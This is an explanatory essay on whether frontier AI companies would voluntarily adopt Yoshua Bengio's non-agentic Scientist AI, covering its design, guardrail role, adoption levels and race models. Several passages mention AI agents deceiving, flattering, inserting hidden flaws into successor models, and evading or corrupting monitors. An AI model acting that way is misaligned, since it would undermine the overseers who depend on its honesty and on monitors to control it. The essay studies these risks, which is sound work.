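# Whether frontier AI developers would adopt non-agentic scientist AI without legal mandates

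## What non-agentic scientist AI is and what adopting it would mean

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an advanced AI system that estimates what is true and does not act. Given a statement about the world, it returns the probability that the statement is true. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, published the design with coauthors in February 2025, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is now trying to build it. By contrast, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), are putting much of their effort into agents, which plan and take actions toward a goal with little human direction. Whether these companies would adopt Scientist AI without a legal mandate depends a good deal on what counts as adoption, because a company could use the design in several ways, some of which would not change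 its agents.

### How developers train models, and what makes one an agent

Developers train today's leading models in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a high probability to whichever word, or piece of a word, comes next. The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces some behavior, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning. Reasoning training uses problems with checkable answers and rewards the model for writing out useful intermediate steps. Agentic training rewards it for finishing tasks with software tools or by dealing with people. Alignment training rewards replies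 that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of.

Both training stages can leave a model with goals that nobody chose. People who write text usually want something, so a model that learns to imitate their writing also learns patterns of goal-seeking. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls the result implicit agency. Reinforcement learning adds whatever the scoring happened to favor. For example, raters often score a pleasing answer above a true one, which teaches the model to flatter.

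*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Scientist AI, divides agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. "Affordances" are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) contrasts a scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. "Goal-directedness" means favoring one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because its moves aim at winning. An ordinary classifier, which sorts inputs into categories and learns only to match the data, is not, although it would acquire a preference of sorts if its designers gave one category double weight in training. "Intelligence" covers learning, memory and reasoning.

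The 2025 paper's main assumption is that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to escape human control in the ways the paper warns about. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goal-directedness and limits the affordances to reporting a probability. If that assumption is right, removing one property should be enough, but the paper proposes restricting two because agency comes in degrees and restricting both provides a safety margin.

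The boundary between agentic and non-agentic AI is less clear than these definitions suggest. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter pointed out that a developer could easily train a system to classify chess moves by quality, and that only the label on its output separates this classifier from a chess player. This is a good point, and Bengio and colleagues concede a similar one, that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back what happened. So "non-agentic" describes a model together with the way people have connected it to the world. The objection leaves intact a narrower claim, that a model has much less opportunity to pick up goals of its own if no step of its training rewards an answer for its effects. Because such a system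 is so easy to convert into an agent, it could still be useful to a company that sells agents.

### From a question to a probability

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the observed data. An inference machine then uses those theories to calculate the probability that a candidate answer to a question is correct.

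Each theory T carries a weight, which is the product of two numbers. One is the likelihood, meaning how probable the theory makes the data D already observed. The other is the prior, which favors short theories: every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits cost it a factor of 1,024. The answer is the average of what all the theories predict, each counted according to its weight:

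P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), where P(T | D) is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T).

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

A scientist AI takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system is given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but they measure how likely a piece of text is to continue in a certain way, not whether it is true. To keep the two apart, LawZero plans to relabel the training data. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of executed programs would be labeled as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim made by some source. A million web pages declaring the Earth flat would then teach the system something about the people who write such pages, without establishing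 that the Earth is flat.

The averaging matters most when a mistake would do serious harm. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch; the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose two theories fit the test results equally well. The shorter theory implies that the patch is sound and has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm. The other, which takes three more bits to state, implies that the patch opens a security hole and has a 90 percent chance of causing serious harm. The three extra bits make the longer theory one-eighth as probable, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the averaged probability of harm is 8/9 × 0.01 + 1/9 × 0.90, or about 0.11. A system that used only the single best theory would have reported 0.01. An operator who tolerates a risk of up to 5 percent would reject the patch at 0.11 but deploy it at 0.01.

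The terms have changed slightly since 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the core of the system the predictor, which is what a company would be adopting. The paper offers a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety, but it only lists requirements for relabeling the data and doesn't give a finished algorithm.

### Three uses

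One of three uses Bengio and colleagues proposed for the system in 2025 is as a tool for scientists. It would weigh competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments, the results would be added to the data, and the cycle would repeat. Scientists might use it to study whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a policy will cut carbon emissions.

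The system could also serve as a guardrail that screens an agent's proposed actions for harm. Safety rules are usually vague, so the guardrail first generates the plausible readings of a rule. It then estimates the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. The same check can cover the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. In response to a further query, it estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

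The remaining use is research on AI itself, particularly on whether and how anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely. An agent its developers don't trust makes a poor assistant for this work, because it might propose code with a hidden flaw that serves its own goals. A system without goals would be a better adviser, if it is as honest as its designers intend.

### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal on June 3, 2025, to turn the design into working systems. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that AI research had long taken human intelligence, including its agency, as its model, and asked whether that was still wise as machines approached human competence. The organization began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio had founded, with a technical team of more than 15 researchers. Its launch statement, LawZero (2025), says it is a nonprofit to insulate its work from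 market and government pressures that could compromise safety. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Canada and Germany have since committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it, as LawZero (2026) announced in September.

No company can buy Scientist AI yet. According to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article by Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Any forecast of what developers will do with the full design therefore concerns a system they have not been able to try.

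### Four levels of adoption

A company could adopt the design at four levels. They run roughly from the cheapest to the most costly.

**Level one is a science product sold beside the agents.** The company sells laboratories a system that assesses hypotheses and proposes experiments. This costs about as much as any new product. The company changes nothing else, so its agents are no safer than before.

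**Level two: a guardrail on the agents.** The company leaves its agents unchanged and uses the predictor to check their actions before they take effect. Developers already monitor their agents, so the predictor would replace or reinforce existing monitors. It would still cost the company money. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the agent cannot easily get around it, and whenever the guardrail wrongly blocks an action, a customer doesn't get work they wanted.

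At **level three**, the company still sells agents but replaces its current way of making them with one built on the predictor. Software uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety condition, then chooses an action based on those estimates. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that interviews researchers, that training such an agent would probably take as much computing power as training the most advanced models, which is beyond LawZero's means.

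**Level four: replacement.** The company stops building agents. It sells predictions and explanations, and people decide what to do with them.

The two middle levels could arguably be swapped. Retraining everything on a new principle looks more expensive than adding a monitor, but a company pays for the monitor every day that its agents run, so the monitor could end up costing more. Level four differs from the others because the company gives up a line of business as well as a method.

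People who disagree about voluntary adoption often have different levels in mind. Someone who says that no company will ever give up agents is talking about level four, and could be right even if every large developer installs a guardrail. Bengio's emphasis has changed. The 2025 paper presented Scientist AI chiefly as an alternative to agents, and offered the guardrail in case developers built agents anyway. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio granted that earlier talks had heavily emphasized the non-agentic side, accepted that the world is demanding agents, and described the guardrail as a first step, with an agentic version to follow. That is a much smaller request of companies, but it weakens the original promise, because the finished product at level three again pursues goals in the world, even if its core does not.

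### What counts as a mandate

A mandate is a law that requires or forbids a type of AI design. A ban on general-purpose agents above some capability threshold would be a mandate, and would push companies to level four for the systems it covered. A law that barred agents from operating a power grid without an independent, non-agentic guardrail would also be a mandate, but would require only level two. Whether companies need a mandate is therefore a separate question for each level, and the answer may differ.

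Law can also influence a company without prescribing a design. Liability rules, made by legislatures and courts, determine who pays when a product does damage. They can make an agent very expensive to sell, but a developer that thinks its agents are worth the risk may keep selling them and pay for the harm or insure against it. Governments can also set terms in their purchasing contracts. A health ministry might buy only systems that carry a guardrail, and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else instead. In both cases, outsiders use the law to change what a developer's choice costs, but the developer still makes the choice. Much regulation, such as a duty to report accidents, works the same way.

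Some kinds of pressure are hard to distinguish from a mandate. If damages grew so large that no insurer would cover an agent and no company could risk selling one, liability would work much like a ban. A government that was the only customer for some kind of system could in practice dictate how companies built it. However strong the pressure, though, there is no mandate as long as a developer willing to bear the cost may lawfully keep building and selling the agent.

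Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that people might misuse Scientist AI or convert it into an agent, and wrote that technical solutions alone could not deal with such risks. The remedies they listed were legislation, regulatory frameworks, legal incentives and international treaties, which could include both mandates and weaker measures.

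## The case that companies will not give up agents unless the law makes them

People who doubt that companies would adopt scientist AI voluntarily argue that a chief executive could share all of Bengio's fears and still build agents, because customers want them and rivals will sell them. They conclude that only a law binding every company at once would change what companies build.

### Buyers pay for finished work

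A business that wants to pay its suppliers less could use Scientist AI to estimate which of them would accept a lower price, but its staff would still have to write the emails, haggle and amend the contracts. An agent could do all of that. The business would presumably pay more for the agent because it would save hours of wages, while Scientist AI would save only the thinking that comes before the work.

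The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, years before Bengio proposed Scientist AI. Gwern uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only informs people, who then decide and act. Google Maps, for instance, picks a route, but the user still has to drive. Gwern regards such advice as a substitute for what people want. Drivers want to reach their destination without driving, and investors would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that expires within microseconds.

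Gwern also argues that people slow the machine down. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, a faster program can at most double the speed of decisions, while a competitor without a supervisor has no such limit.

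This problem grows as Scientist AI improves. As its predictions get better, people account for a larger share of the time a task still takes, so customers gain more by connecting it to a system that acts.

Some of Gwern's evidence comes from "advanced chess," in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern also mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to recommending videos through reinforcement learning. The US Air Force had so much trouble hiring pilots to oversee its drones that Gwern saw signs of the job turning into rubber-stamping.

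Chess and trading suit the argument unusually well, since speed matters in both and the score is never in doubt. In drug development the slow step is often the clinical trial, and taking out the person who reads the prediction would save very little. Trading also shows what removing people can cost. Gwern brings up Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software went wrong and lost money faster than its staff could work out what was happening. The essay allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though Gwern expects the pressure to persist and buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. (Gwern thinks they will in fact be better, because a system that can act also learns and reasons better, but that is a separate claim about capability.)

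Bengio largely agrees about the demand. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, recalls Bengio saying at the 2025 World Economic Forum in Davos that companies were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck." Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible." According to Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* (2025), business leaders at the same meeting complained that AI had not yet improved their profits, and much of the optimism there concerned agents that would act for workers as well as inform them. Some of that optimism came from people who sell agents, such as Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, so it is weaker evidence of demand than the complaints are.

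Bengio answers that society doesn't need agents to enjoy the benefits of AI. In an interview for Booth (2025), *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he called the supposed choice between agents and scientific progress a false one. That may well be right, but a doubter can accept it and still expect companies to build agents. A company decides what to build based on what it can charge for, and a cure for cancer that needs no agents would not bring in the revenue it hoped to earn by automating office work. Investors counting on that revenue add to the pressure to build agents.

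### Why holding back alone is costly

Companies could all decline to meet the demand for agents, but each has a reason to meet it even if the others don't. A simple game with two companies and invented payoffs shows why. "Adopt" means level four, replacing agents with Scientist AI. The table shows one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival adopts | Rival builds agents |
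|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company builds agents** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival adopts scientist AI, the company gets 3 by adopting it too and 4 by building agents. If the rival builds agents, the company gets 0 by adopting scientist AI and 2 by building agents. The company does better by building agents whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both build agents and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had adopted scientist AI.

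This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Bengio applied to AI companies in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Bengio said that a company that put safety first would hold back a dangerous model, and would then drop out of the race and become irrelevant. The zero in the table therefore stands for lost influence as well as lost sales. Bengio also told Goldman that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. A company may be unwilling to drop out precisely because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

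A mandate would take away the option of building agents and leave each company with 3. Companies could therefore sincerely want a law and keep building agents until they get one. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, paraphrased Anthropic's position as roughly that what the company expects to do later probably ought to be illegal, but that others would do it more dangerously if Anthropic abstained. Bengio accepted this paraphrase.

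Governments face similar competitive pressure. Bengio said in the same interview that they are unwilling to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage. A national mandate would stop a company's domestic rivals from selling agents, but it wouldn't stop foreign companies from selling them abroad. The reasons to doubt that companies will act without a law are therefore also, to some extent, reasons to expect that the law will be hard to pass.

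The outcome depends on the payoffs, however. If the lone builder's payoff fell from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a serious accident had made customers wary of agents, a company that expected its rival to adopt would do better by adopting too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. If it expected its rival to build agents, it would still prefer to build them, getting 2 instead of 0. Either outcome can last once both companies have settled on it, and assuring each company that the other will adopt is enough to bring about the better one.

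They would need a great deal of assurance. If p is the probability that the rival adopts, adopting is the better bet only when

3p > 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 0.8. More rivals make this harder. If a company has ten, and each is independently 95 percent likely to keep its promise, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 percent. One defector might be enough to take the customers.

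If the lone adopter's payoff also rises, from 0 to 2.2, each company does better by adopting, whatever its rival does. It gets 3 rather than 2.5 if the rival adopts and 2.2 rather than 2 if the rival doesn't, so neither company needs assurance about what the other will do. Both changes are necessary. If the lone adopter gets 2.2 but the lone builder still gets 4, each company wants to do the opposite of the other. One adopts and the other builds agents, so the public still has to live with the agents.

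For the lone adopter's payoff to exceed 2, a company must do better without agents than with them even while its rival goes on selling them. In business terms, it gains only if

damages avoided + safety premium > revenue lost + added cost.

The avoided damages are what the company would have paid for harm done by its agents, and the safety premium is the extra amount customers will pay for the safer product. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents would bring in $10 billion a year, while predictions would bring in $4 billion before any premium and cost $500 million more to produce. The company would gain from switching to predictions only if the avoided damages and safety premium together exceeded $6.5 billion. If it kept its agents and added a guardrail that blocked 2 percent of their paid work and cost $300 million to run, they would need to exceed only $500 million.

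A company deciding whether to give up agents has no financial reason to count much of the harm it would prevent. It saves nothing by preventing injuries to people who could not have made it pay compensation. It also remains exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival's agents. These are reasons to expect companies to adopt scientist AI less often than would be good for everyone, even if their managers calculate perfectly.

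### A race in which teams cut safety by degrees

The two-company game treats safety as a yes-or-no choice, but real companies can cut safety partially. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which they can. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

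Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to differ widely, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for no benefit. That costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain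 and cost are equal, at

s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if the formula gives a number above 1.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance. If two teams are only half as hostile to each other (e = 0.5), they keep full safety. The number of competitors and how hostile they are to one another can therefore matter as much as the technology, and the model gives some support to mergers, joint projects and agreements among rivals.

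In the model, knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent. When capabilities are public, a leader who sees a close second has to cut safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish benchmark scores with each new AI model, so their situation is probably closer to this version than to the one in which no team knows even its own capabilities.

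How far these results apply to AI companies depends on the model's assumptions. Teams earn nothing until one of them wins the single prize at the finish, and more safety always means a lower score. The model also leaves out customers, insurers and regulators. Frontier developers sell products throughout the race, so they can lose business over an accident long before anyone wins. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, one reader objected that teams would have some incentive to be safe because an AI has to be safe in certain respects to work in the real world. The discussion also includes a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model.

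Under the model, companies could still adopt some safer designs without a law. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, and LawZero is attempting something similar. If Scientist AI reached capability parity, meaning it performed as well as an ordinary AI model of the same size and training cost, a team would gain nothing in the race by refusing it, and the model would predict full safety without any law. But parity in answering questions wouldn't be enough at level four, where the company also gives up the revenue from agents' work.

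### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Most versions of this argument concern tool AI in general. The LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology*, for example, cites Gwern approvingly and calls it implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. People who apply the argument to Scientist AI by name have mostly done so in questions to Bengio, who has conceded much of it.

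In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues hoped to inspire developers, among others, to concentrate on general AI systems that are not full agents. Bengio sounded far less hopeful that April, after the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025). An audience member said that agents promised a great deal of money and that the public liked them because they could do in half an hour what takes a person two or three hours. The audience member then asked how anyone could convince the top labs not to develop them. "We're not going to be able to do that," Bengio replied, adding that the companies' survival was at stake. Bengio saw no option except regulation and governance.

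That exchange was about level four, where both parts of the doubters' case fully apply. The company would be withdrawing the product its customers want while its rivals kept selling it. Without a mandate, it would do this only if agents became much less profitable.

At level three the company still sells agents, so the point about buyers no longer applies, provided that the new agents work as well as the old ones. Competition is still a concern, but a milder one. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that a leading company would hesitate to move 20 percent of its staff to an unproven method, because a failure would leave it behind its main competitor. According to 80,000 Hours, Bengio had a similar impression from talking to people inside the companies. He thought they could afford the money, but that the race took all their attention. A convincing demonstration would reduce much of this concern, which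 is about timing and risk. The concern also applies less to a company that is already losing, which has less to give up and might try a different method in the hope of leaping ahead. Wiblin raised that possibility and Bengio found it plausible, though neither named a candidate.

The case is weak against guardrails, because the customer still gets an agent. An automated check doesn't put a person back into every decision, so Gwern's point about delay mostly disappears, except in work such as high-frequency trading where even a brief check is too slow. Bengio expects a guardrail to be much easier to sell than a new training method because it is an add-on. A monitor as capable as the agent might double the computing bill, but companies settle questions of price without legislation. The expense isn't wholly new either, since Anthropic, as Wiblin noted, was already using its Mythos model to monitor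 Mythos itself. The case is even weaker against level one, because a company that sells Scientist AI to laboratories gives up nothing.

Doubters can use the race model to argue that competition could weaken guardrails even if every company adopted them. Someone has to set a guardrail's risk limit, and Bengio thinks society should do it. Without a law, the company sets it, and each blocked action gives a customer a reason to switch to a rival with a higher limit. Each company might then raise its limit a little, see the others do the same, and raise it again, so that the guardrails block fewer and fewer actions.

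## The case that companies would adopt it once it works

Bengio agrees that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks a technical advance could change the payoffs. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that companies take excessive risks because they don't know how to build systems with strong safety guarantees while staying competitive. If they had a way to do both, "it would be in their commercial advantage to use it," and he expected most of them to choose it.

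The argument concerns levels two and three, where a company keeps selling agents, so it is consistent with Bengio's admission a year earlier that nobody could persuade the top labs not to build them.

### Where the commercial advantage would come from

A company would have little reason to switch to a safe method that only matched the performance of its current one. It would have to relabel its training data and retrain its models, and its customers might notice no difference. The company would benefit only if the new models performed better or customers paid for the extra safety.

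Bengio thinks a model trained to reason in explicit steps about causes will cope better with unfamiliar situations, although nobody has tested this at full scale. He also told 80,000 Hours that reliability will become a crucial selling point as agents spread. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a safer but less capable system could find buyers in fields such as banking and the military, where a single bad action can be disastrous. Bengio said early versions would probably start there.

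Some businesses seem to want this. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), Andrew Nathaniel Forde, the head of AI research at KPMG Canada, describes a widening "trust gap" that keeps companies from using AI throughout their operations. He compares AI with bridges, which people cross without worrying because they trust the engineers and inspectors behind them. Forde is not a neutral source, since KPMG advises companies on AI. A nervous bank might also be satisfied with something simpler, such as having an employee approve large payments.

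The advantage would also shrink if ordinary safety methods improved. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that LawZero's product was only 10 percent better and nobody bought it, the staff would still open champagne. That would be good for the public, but it means the commercial case for Scientist AI depends on current methods falling well short.

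Developers also have a reason of their own to want an honest system. They increasingly use AI to do AI research, and a deceptive model could introduce hidden flaws into its successor. The company would be the first to lose control of its product, although Bengio presents this as a danger to everyone.

Bengio said that most companies would choose a method that was both safe and capable. Wiblin added, "Depending on the cost," and Bengio agreed. Bengio expects the cost to be similar to that of current models, because Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural networks and much the same training techniques. Improvements that companies make to their models' memory, for example, should carry over.

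Even so, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments would need to regulate, because some companies would do the dangerous thing even with a good alternative available. He thinks a working method would make such laws easier to pass, since governments could no longer assume that safety rules would hold back their own companies.

### Why the guardrail comes first

Bengio wants to begin with the guardrail because it is an add-on. He sees a weakness in each of the two kinds of monitor that companies already use. One is a small network trained to recognize particular harms, which a more capable agent may learn to get around. The other is a full-size language model, which may be capable enough but is built the same way as the agent it monitors and might be deceptive too. Bengio compares this second kind to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

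A company that already runs a full-size model as a monitor is paying for something close to what Bengio proposes, so the predictor might add little to its running costs. Training the predictor could still be expensive if it had to be as capable as the agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm, but this depends on a smaller model matching a large agent at that task, which nobody has yet shown is possible.

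The first guardrail would probably not meet the conditions for Bengio's mathematical guarantees. He accepts this because he doesn't know how much time is left, and he wants a research program with something useful to offer whenever it is needed. A rough guardrail would reduce the risk somewhat while LawZero worked on the agentic version.

The technology site BGR pointed out in June 2025 that the guardrail will work only if AI firms, or the organizations that use their systems, deploy it. Be Giant describes LawZero's goal as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI, instead of leaving it with the few companies that build it. A bank could, in principle, place a guardrail between an agent and its customers' accounts, needing only the permission of the agent's developer. Frontier developers would then have less power to block the plan by ignoring it. But a bank's guardrail would not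 cover the agents that developers run on their own computers, including those doing AI research, the use that alarms Bengio most.

### From small demonstrations to a full-size model

After the guardrail, LawZero has to persuade someone to pay for a full-size model. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours.

One approach is to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). LawZero would compare each with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, to see whether the new model was more honest and equally capable. These models would be too small to compete with commercial products, but the comparison would be fair.

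The other experiment starts with a larger model that someone else has trained and continues its training with LawZero's method. This is much cheaper than starting from scratch and gives a more capable model, but it loses the mathematical guarantee. Bengio hopes scores on tests of deception will improve steadily as the extra training continues, with no loss of ability.

Showing that a model's ability hasn't fallen may be difficult. LawZero found that most openly available models score lower on benchmarks after a little extra training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. If so, a drop in a LawZero model's score could mean that the method had damaged the model, or only that the model had lost an unfair advantage. A company that didn't want to switch could easily choose the first explanation.

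By April, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. Bengio expected to have hundreds of millions soon, which he considered enough for a proof of concept. He thought the results might persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to put in the billions needed for a full-size model.

Governments have acted before companies. In February, Canada and Germany identified LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September, they committed money that will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

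### Why companies have not invested already

Wiblin objected to Bengio that if Scientist AI would be more capable as well as safer, companies should already be spending money on it. Bengio replied that the companies probably didn't understand what he was doing, and that this was partly his own fault because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also thought they had little attention to spare because they were focused on small improvements to their current approach.

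The first excuse no longer holds. LawZero released a paper with its mathematical framework on July 2, as announced in its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Five months later, there is no public sign that any company has tested or adopted LawZero's work. The nearest thing is a July statement to Patriquin by Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, that she envisioned working with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to build the method into their systems.

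This silence is only weak evidence against Bengio's prediction. LawZero has no product to test until 2027, the published theory leaves much of the engineering undone, and companies often keep their experiments secret. But it means his prediction of how companies would respond to a working method rests on his reading of their incentives and on private conversations.

The attention explanation is plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from the possibility that researchers at the companies have looked at the idea and doubt it will work. Goldman reports that Bengio admitted few of the researchers and organizations concerned with catastrophic AI risk share his confidence in a technical solution. Bengio suspects groupthink inside the companies, where people want to believe that their current safety methods will succeed. He acknowledged that he has the same kind of bias about his own work.

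Companies might also think their effort is better spent improving current methods. Wiblin said many safety researchers reason that if the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and fixing the worst faults would cut it to 10 percent, those fixes remove 40 percentage points of risk and a perfect method could remove only the last 10. Bengio answered that companies should do both, since the new approach would cost a fraction of what they already spend. That seems right for society, because a 10 percent chance of disaster would still be intolerable, but a company that would bear only part of the harm has less reason to agree.

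### Who would take the gamble

Wiblin's example of a leading company moving 20 percent of its staff to the new method can be put as a simple bet. Let q be the probability that the method works, G what the company gains if it does, and L what it loses if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking when

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (G + L).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading company would gain 5 if a bet on scientist AI succeeded and lose 10 if it failed, because it would lose its lead. It should bet only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. A company far behind might gain 10 or lose 1, so a chance of just over 9 percent would be enough. If a demonstration raised everyone's estimate from 30 to 70 percent, the leader would change its mind, while the company behind should have started already.

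The leader could also try the approach with a small team before moving a fifth of the staff, since continuing to train an existing model is cheap by a frontier developer's standards. A company that won't spare even a small team probably has some objection other than how much it would have to commit.

For the company that is behind, the gain of 10 depends on Scientist AI being better than what its rivals sell. If it is only as good, the company will have spent heavily and still be behind, unless customers will pay more for safety. If it is better, richer rivals could copy it quickly, since most of it uses tools they already have. Copying would be good for safety, but the prospect of being copied makes going first less attractive.

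Bengio was more interested in governments than in struggling companies. He would prefer a coalition of countries to fund the most advanced AI, so that no single company or government controlled it. Wiblin said that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia could hardly compete with the largest companies using the same methods, but might have a chance with a different one. Bengio agreed and added that safety technology would give these countries something to bargain with. The Canadian and German funding fits this government-led version of the idea better than anything a company has done.

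Even good experimental results might not be enough to persuade companies. Wiblin worried that they were moving too fast to notice the results, and Bengio agreed that they "might not pay attention." Besides stronger evidence, he hoped for public pressure and for legal incentives such as liability, which might make investing in safety profitable even in the short term. None of these is a mandate, but Bengio doesn't count on a better design alone to win companies over.

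### What Bengio came to expect during 2026

In January, Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to solve the problem. Now he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it in "a reasonable number of years." His optimism was about the science, and he also warned that a safe method could be misused for political ends. LawZero appointed a board partly to help decide whom it should work with.

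Bengio's tone toward the companies was much harsher by October 8, when the publication Transformer published his open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, even though the companies are asking for it.

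In the April interview he said that companies "don't have a choice" about taking risks, because they lacked a method that was both safe and competitive. In his October letter he acknowledged the pressure from shareholders and rivals, but he rejected the argument that each company must get there first and wrote that everyone involved had had a choice for years. If he is right, company leaders have already passed up chances to be safer, and a new method might change their behavior less than he suggested in April. But a leader who refused to slow down might still adopt a safe method that performs equally well, because the company would give up less by adopting it than by slowing down.

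Bengio seems to trust voluntary change less than he did, and he now puts more weight on building an alternative outside the companies. The letter stresses that LawZero answers to no shareholders and mentions a plan to secure "billions more," roughly what he had said a full-size model would need. With that much money, LawZero could perhaps train the model without a frontier developer's help, but it would still need developers or their customers to use it.

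The letter could also make adoption harder. Wiblin had told listeners that staff at frontier companies were a particularly important audience for the proposal. The people most likely to argue for a LawZero guardrail inside a company are the safety-minded employees Bengio is urging to leave. Bengio concedes that they have more information and resources there than outsiders do, but LawZero needs researchers, and he evidently thinks they would do more good elsewhere.

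Bengio has kept asking for regulation despite his doubts about it. On October 13, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that Bengio had signed another open letter, which called for an international AI regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public.

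## What company leaders say about autonomous agents

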